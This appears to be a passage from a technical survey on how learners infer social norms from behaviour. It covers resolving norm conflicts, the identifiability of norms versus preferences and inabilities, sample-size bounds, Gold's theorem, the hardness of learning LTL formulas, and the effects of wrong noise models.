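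Other systems apply a general policy to all conflicts. Lawyers have long used such policies, such as letting a newer norm override an older one (*lex posterior*) or letting the norm from the higher authority win (*lex superior*). The method in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) lets the user choose the policy, then looks for a set of compatible norms that keeps the most important and relevant ones. For agents that learn norms by being told them, *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) settles conflicts using the order in which the agent learned the norms and whether one applies to a narrower range of behaviour than another.

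A general policy can be used before any conflicts have been observed, but people may not follow it. In *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values*, Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues (2018) compared such policies with people's choices for an app that shares family members' locations. A child might have agreed to share her location with her father whenever she is at the park, and also agreed not to share it between three and five o'clock. If she is at the park at four, the app has to break one of these agreements.

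In one study, 396 people played a parent or an eight-year-old child in a series of short scenarios and wrote sharing rules for them. In 1,067 cases, a participant wrote two conflicting rules and then said which should take priority. Participants favoured the newer rule 65.5% of the time, so *lex posterior*, the principle that a later rule overrides an earlier one, would have been wrong in about a third of the conflicts.

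Kayal and colleagues hoped to do better by using people's values. Participants divided a pie chart among friendship, privacy, safety, independence and responsibility to show how much each mattered to them, and did the same for how much each rule promoted these values. For each value, the model favours the rule whose share is closer to the participant's own. The researchers then combined this with the order of the rules and with whether each rule was an obligation or a prohibition:

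| Information used | Conflicts predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Order only | 68.4% |
| Order and values, with the participant's own ratings of the rules | 72.3% |
| Order and values, with all participants' average ratings of the rules | 74.4% |
| Order and type of norm | 77.6% |
| All of these | 77.9% |

Values helped, but they added only 0.3 percentage points, or about three conflicts, once the model was given which rule was the obligation. This may be partly because the model compares values by how close their percentages are. If safety makes up 40% of a parent's chart, a rule with 90% for safety is further away than one with 10%, so judging by safety alone, the model ranks the less protective rule higher.

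Participants preferred the obligation to the prohibition 62.9% of the time. In this app an obligation usually means sharing a location, which parents may want for safety. The estimated effect of safety halved when the model also included the type of norm, so the apparent effect of type may partly reflect safety. A learner that inferred from these conflicts that obligations generally take priority over prohibitions could make serious mistakes in other settings, such as a hospital, where a duty to keep relatives informed can conflict with a ban on disclosing a patient's records.

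## How far norms can be identified from finite, noisy behaviour

Seeing more behaviour reduces some of a learner's uncertainty about norms, but some remains however much it sees. A thousand more conflicts from the location-sharing app might not show whether its users put obligations first or just want to know where their children are, though a few conflicts from a hospital might.

### What makes a norm identifiable

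A norm N predicts behaviour only in combination with an environment E, the agents' goals R, and a model of compliance M, which describes how often agents obey and how they choose among their options. Together these give a probability P(D | N, E, R, M) for any observations D. N is identifiable if every rival hypothesis predicts a different distribution of observations. If a rival predicts the same distribution, the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever is observed, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Similarly, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes that no estimator that uses only behaviour can distinguish two rewards that lead to the same behaviour.

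Whether a learner can identify a norm depends on what it knows about people's goals. It can identify a ban on aisle B if it knows that shoppers would otherwise sometimes use the aisle. If it doesn't know what shoppers want, it has to consider pairs of a norm and a goal, and "the aisle is banned" explains the behaviour no better than "nobody likes the aisle". Behaviour can also identify a norm only partly. The choices of the supervisor with two doors to guard revealed a range for the ratio of her norm weights, but no exact value.

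### Norms that predict the same behaviour

Cranefield and colleagues use a map with two roads from a to d, one through b and one through c. The norms "after a, don't go to b" and "after a, go to c" allow the same journeys on this map, so permitted journeys don't distinguish them. Sanctions don't distinguish them either, because by their definitions a traveller who turns towards b breaks both norms at the same step.

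Sanctions help distinguish two very similar norms, "never visit b" and "visit c at some point". A traveller breaks the first on arriving at b, but breaks the second only when the journey ends without a visit to c. If people punish violations at once, the timing of the punishment shows which norm they are enforcing.

A learner that confuses equivalent norms will still act correctly as long as the map stays the same. The mistake matters if somebody adds a third road through e, because the ban on b allows that road and the duty to visit c rules it out.

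A rule against something nobody wants to do also has no visible effect on behaviour. A museum may forbid visitors to lick the statues, but they would behave the same way without the rule. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a corresponding result for rewards, that with a fixed start and fixed dynamics, the reward can be changed freely anywhere the behaviour never goes. Kasenberg and Scheutz's comparison with random behaviour sensibly provides no support for rules that nobody could break, but it can't show that a group lacks such rules.

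If visitors are noisily rational, each has a tiny chance of licking a statue, so the ban is identifiable in principle. But if that chance is one in a million, the learner needs to watch about three million visits to raise the odds of the ban 20-fold.

A permission is hard to infer if nobody uses it. Suppose a museum bans visitors from its staff lift unless they have a medical need, but no visitor with such a need ever comes. The record then looks the same as it would under a total ban. If one does come and uses the lift, the learner still has to work out whether she had permission or broke the rule.

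People's mistakes can create the missing opportunities. Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026), in *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, simulate players who can help one another at a cost. Some always help, some never do, and some help only players with a good reputation. If everybody had a good reputation, unconditional and conditional helpers would behave identically. But the players sometimes fail to help by accident or misjudge each other, so bad reputations keep appearing. The preliminary results show that more observations reduce an observer's uncertainty about the mix of strategies. (The observer in this model chooses the norm, so it doesn't have to infer that.)

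Inability also produces regular behaviour, so the learner in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* can't distinguish forbidden states from those where a violation is already inevitable. Watching vehicles with different brakes partly resolves this ambiguity. At 50 km/h, a car with good brakes needs about 14 metres to stop, and a van with brakes half as strong needs about 28. A learner that watches careful drivers of both sees cars travelling at this speed between 14 and 28 metres from a red light, and can infer that the law allows it.

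### A norm or a preference

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse of norm inference: the learner knows the constraints and infers the reward. In a result that matters for both problems, they show that under fairly general conditions, a noisily rational agent that keeps its expected costs within a limit behaves exactly like an agent with no limit and a different reward. That reward is the original minus a fixed penalty per unit of cost.

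They illustrate the problem with one state and two actions, worth 0 and 2. Suppose the actions are taking the ordinary lane and taking the fast lane, and a commuter's permit covers the fast lane on at most 75% of trips. With β = 1 and no limit, he would use the fast lane on 88% of trips, so the permit holds him to exactly 75%. A commuter with no limit who values the fast lane at only 1.10 would also use it on 75% of trips. The learner can't tell the two commuters apart, however many trips it observes. Even given the permit's limit, it can infer only that the fast lane is worth at least 1.10 to the permit holder.

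The two commuters behave differently when circumstances change. If roadworks make the ordinary lane worse by 1, the permit holder stays at 75% and the other commuter goes up to 89%. A learner watching the permit holder would then need about 40 trips, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of a limit.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe all the rewards that fit a given behaviour. Starting from the true reward, one can raise the value of whatever a limit is holding back, up to any amount. One can lower the value of anything the agent never does. And one can apply potential shaping, which moves reward from one moment to another:

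r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + η(s) − γ E[η(s′)]

where η is any function of the state and s′ is the next state. Suppose that everyone who walks out of a shop unpaid must then cross the car park. With γ = 0.9, a fine of 10 in the car park and a fine of 9 at the door deter theft equally well, so behaviour doesn't show where the offence takes place. It would matter if the shop opened a second exit onto the street.

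A learned reward provably carries over to all slightly different dynamics and to every limit only if the learner has recovered the true reward up to a constant. This is impossible if the reward can be any function and there is more than one state. It is possible if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the designer can check in advance whether the features are suitable. A norm learner restricts its hypotheses in a similar way when it uses a fixed grammar or list of candidates. The restriction breaks ties by assumption, so the learner will be wrong if the real norm isn't among its hypotheses.

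They also give an upper bound on the number of demonstrations needed. With ten features of size at most 1, a tolerance of 0.1, a 5% chance of failure and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 19,000 trajectories of 42 steps each. Fewer may well be enough. But the bound guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the demonstrator when judged by the demonstrator's reward, and the learner may still have inferred the wrong reward.

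### A goal or a mistake

The discussion so far has assumed that the learner knows how people turn their goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy and so contains all of the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R). Even if the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, every possible reward is compatible with π, because some planner turns that reward into π. One such planner ignores its input and always returns π.

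One might reply that such planners are contrived and that the observer should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and show that these three are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and does π regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what π does, and always takes the best immediate action.
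- The person wants to avoid doing what π does, and always takes the worst immediate action.

A short program can turn any explanation that fits into one of these, by running the explanation to obtain π and then adding a trivial planner and reward. They can therefore be only slightly longer than the simplest explanation. A realistic account of a human has to include the size of each bias, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an account is longer, though they don't prove it. They do show that it is about as long as its mirror image, in which the person has the opposite goals and the opposite planner. (All this assumes a programming language that can express the conversions briefly.)

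Applied to norms, the result allows several theories of the same behaviour, some of them strange. Shoppers who queue and pay may be obeying a norm against theft, they may enjoy queueing, or they may have a norm that requires theft and reliably do the opposite of what they intend. Watching them in other shops doesn't help, because the last theory predicts the same behaviour as the first everywhere. Observing sanctions or asking questions doesn't help either, because a policy also covers how people sanction others and how they answer. Using sanctions or answers as evidence requires assuming that people broadly mean them.

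Armstrong and Mindermann say that the result is "no reason for despair". People face the same problem and still often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. They must therefore share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone, and a learner could use these too. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite attempts to infer preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and a method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic errors.

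This answer seems sufficient for most norm inference. The Boltzmann rule with a positive β rules out people who always do the opposite of what they want, which is hardly a controversial assumption. It doesn't rule out people who enjoy queueing, so the learner still needs to know something about their goals. A newcomer who only wants to avoid trouble may not need to choose between the theories, because they all predict that the same actions will get people shouted at. The choice matters more for a robot that has to help people get what they want.

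### How many observations rule out the false norms

Suppose that an agent not bound by a norm would comply with it anyway with probability q at each independent opportunity. The chance that it complies n times in a row is qⁿ. If there are K false norms, the chance that at least one of them goes unviolated is at most K qⁿ, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This is true even if the norms overlap. To keep the chance below δ, the learner needs

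n ≥ ln(K/δ) / ln(1/q)

opportunities to violate each norm. Take K = 68, the number of candidates in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's game, and δ = 5%. If q is 0.12, as for travellers who would rarely take the detour without a ban, four opportunities are enough. If q is 0.88, the learner needs 57.

The number of candidate norms has little effect on how many opportunities the learner needs to observe. Going from 68 candidates to 5.1 million, as in Roy and Huang's largest search, raises the number needed from four to nine in one case and from 57 to 145 in another. How often people would comply without the norm matters far more. If they would comply 99.9% of the time anyway (q = 0.999), the learner needs about 7,200 opportunities even with 68 candidates.

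The observations that count are opportunities to break the norm, which may be much rarer than time steps. The 300 steps observed by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner included no opportunity to break the supposed ban on moving when the river is very dirty. Opportunities must also be independent to count separately. If one shopper takes the same route every day out of habit, 57 trips may provide little more evidence than one.

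The calculation also assumes that nobody breaks a real norm. If people violate real norms 5% of the time and the learner rejects a norm at the first violation, it becomes more likely to reject a real norm the longer it watches. The chance that it has not yet rejected the norm is 81% after four opportunities to violate it and 5% after 57.

The learner can avoid this by tolerating some violations, but it then needs more data. When q is 0.12, six opportunities with one violation allowed keep both kinds of error below 5%. When q is 0.88, the learner has to distinguish a violation rate of 5% from one of 12%, and 400 opportunities with up to 27 violations allowed are enough. If people also violate the norm 12% of the time in that case, they behave the same as they would without it, so no amount of data on their behaviour will reveal it.

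### Learning from permitted behaviour alone

In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved a theorem about languages that seems to rule out learning norms from compliant behaviour. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a simple version of the proof, which also applies to norms.

Suppose a committee either limits how often each member can speak at a meeting, to once, twice or any other number of times, or sets no limit. A learner sees only meetings that comply with the rule, and guesses the rule after each one. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on, even if it never knows that it has succeeded. Gold's theorem implies that no learner can succeed for every possible rule and every order of meetings.

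If a learner sees only meetings that obey the norm, it cannot be guaranteed to identify every finite limit on how often each person may speak and also recognise when there is no limit. Suppose it sees meetings where nobody speaks more than once until it guesses a limit of one, then also sees meetings where people speak twice until it guesses two, and so on. If it always moves on to the next limit, the meetings it sees fit "no limit", but it never settles on that. If it stops raising its guess at some stage and keeps seeing meetings from that stage, it never settles on the limit they follow. For example, a learner that always guesses the strictest limit that fits will find any finite limit but can never discover that there is none.

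Johnson corrects several misreadings of the theorem. The theorem depends only on how the possible rules are related, not on how complicated each one is. They must include an infinite series of rules, each looser than the one before, and a rule that permits everything that any of them permits. The theorem then applies to every learner, including those that prefer simple rules or notice what never happens. Explicit violations would help, however, because the learner could guess "no limit" until it sees somebody told off for speaking a fifth time, which leaves only four possible limits.

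Gold's theorem is less of a threat to norm inference than it sounds. If there are finitely many candidate rules and nobody breaks the true one, a learner that always guesses the strictest rule that fits the examples will eventually be right. Gold also requires the learner to succeed for every possible order of examples. Johnson compares the theorem with Gödel's, which proves that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic but doesn't stop actual calculators from being useful.

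If the meetings are a random sample, the absence of a behaviour is evidence. Suppose that, without a limit, a fifth of meetings would include somebody who spoke more than four times. The chance of seeing no such meeting among 14 is then only about 4%. The counting argument relies on this kind of evidence, which is why it always leaves some chance of error. Johnson points out that an unlucky series of examples can prevent a learner with a fixed deadline from telling even two overlapping languages apart.

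### When the data suffice but the search doesn't

Even if only one formula fits the data, a learner may be unable to find it in a reasonable time. In the standard problem, the learner receives some acceptable and unacceptable trajectories and must find an LTL formula, no longer than a given length, that is true of every acceptable trajectory and false of every unacceptable one. Without the length limit this would be easy, since the formula could list the acceptable trajectories.

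*The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (2021) began the study of how hard it is to learn linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas from examples, and proved that the problem is NP-complete for three restricted versions of LTL. One can check a proposed formula quickly, but no method can always find one quickly unless P = NP. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) proved that learning in full LTL is also NP-hard.

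Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, identified which combinations of operators make formulas without negation or "until" hard to learn. Learning is easy when formulas use only "always" and "and", but NP-complete when they use "eventually" and "and", as in "eventually pay and eventually tip". Two or three different symbols in the trajectories are enough to make it hard. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, proved that learning is NP-complete for LTL and two related logics when formulas can contain any number of operators that join two parts, such as "and".

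A group has a long list of norms, and a trajectory is unacceptable if it breaks any one of them. The learner therefore has to find a list that accounts for every violation without ruling out any acceptable trajectory. Finding the shortest such list is NP-hard even when every norm simply bans one thing.

These results concern the worst case, and real problems may be easier. For example, Roy and Huang's learner quickly found all its target formulas. But those formulas were short, and NP-completeness is a reason to expect trouble with much longer ones.

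### The harm from a wrong noise model

A learner with a wrong model of people's mistakes can become more confident in a false conclusion as it sees more data. Suppose that a norm exists and people violate it 10% of the time, whereas without the norm they would act against it 20% of the time. The learner has the 20% rate right but wrongly expects people bound by the norm to violate it only 1% of the time. It divides the odds that the norm exists by 20 after each violation and multiplies them by about 1.24 after each act of compliance. After 100 opportunities with ten violations, it has divided the odds by about 48,000. With the correct rate of 10%, the same observations would have multiplied the odds by about 39.

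It is safer to expect too many mistakes than too few, up to a point. If the learner expects violations 15% of the time, the same data multiply the odds by 13, so it still reaches the right conclusion, but more slowly. If it expects them 20% of the time, the norm makes no difference to its predictions, so it learns nothing.

A single error rate can't represent every kind of mistake. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, people deviate from rationality in systematic ways, and repeated errors mislead a learner that assumes random noise. Suppose that 5% of people never tip where tipping is the norm, and 70% never tip where it isn't. If one diner fails to tip on ten visits, the ten visits together should divide the odds of a tipping norm by 14. A learner that applies the same percentages to each visit independently divides the odds by 14 ten times, or by nearly 300 billion. It would do better to estimate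 each person's carelessness separately.

### What breaks the ties

Many ties disappear when a learner watches people with other goals or in other surroundings. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result of Amin and Singh that a learner who observes a perfectly rational agent under all possible dynamics can identify its reward, apart from the scale and an added constant, which don't matter. Nobody can do this in practice, but a little variety can help a lot, as the ten tasks in Kim and colleagues' maze did.

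Varied demonstrations help the learner test a suspected norm only if they include someone who would gain by breaking it, like the commuter during the roadworks. A learner who watches a thousand more shoppers with the same list learns nothing new about an aisle that none of them needs.

Sanctions help to separate norms from habits and inability, because people seldom punish someone for dropping a personal habit or for failing to do the impossible. When nearly all of Cranefield and colleagues' travellers complied, sanctions raised initial precision only slightly, from about 55% to 60%. Sanctions helped more as violations became common. They are therefore most useful when behaviour alone reveals little about the norm, but they can't reveal a ban that nobody breaks.

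A newcomer can test a suspected norm by breaking it. For example, it could lick a statue and see whether a guard objects. But one unpunished attempt is weak evidence against the norm if people let most violations go. The newcomer may also do harm, or get a bad reputation that changes how people treat it.

Questions are safer, and seven well-chosen ones are enough for 68 candidates if each answer eliminates half of those remaining. Roy and Huang's learner needed even fewer after its labelled examples, but its teacher never made a mistake. If a teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, each answer shifts the odds by a factor of nine but eliminates no candidate for certain.

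A learner can also ask about situations that never arise. No journey on the present map can distinguish a ban on b from a duty to go through c, but a traveller can say whether a road through e would be allowed if someone built one. Her answer is useful only if she has a view and reports it honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values change with the order of the questions, so the learner needs a noise model for the answers too.
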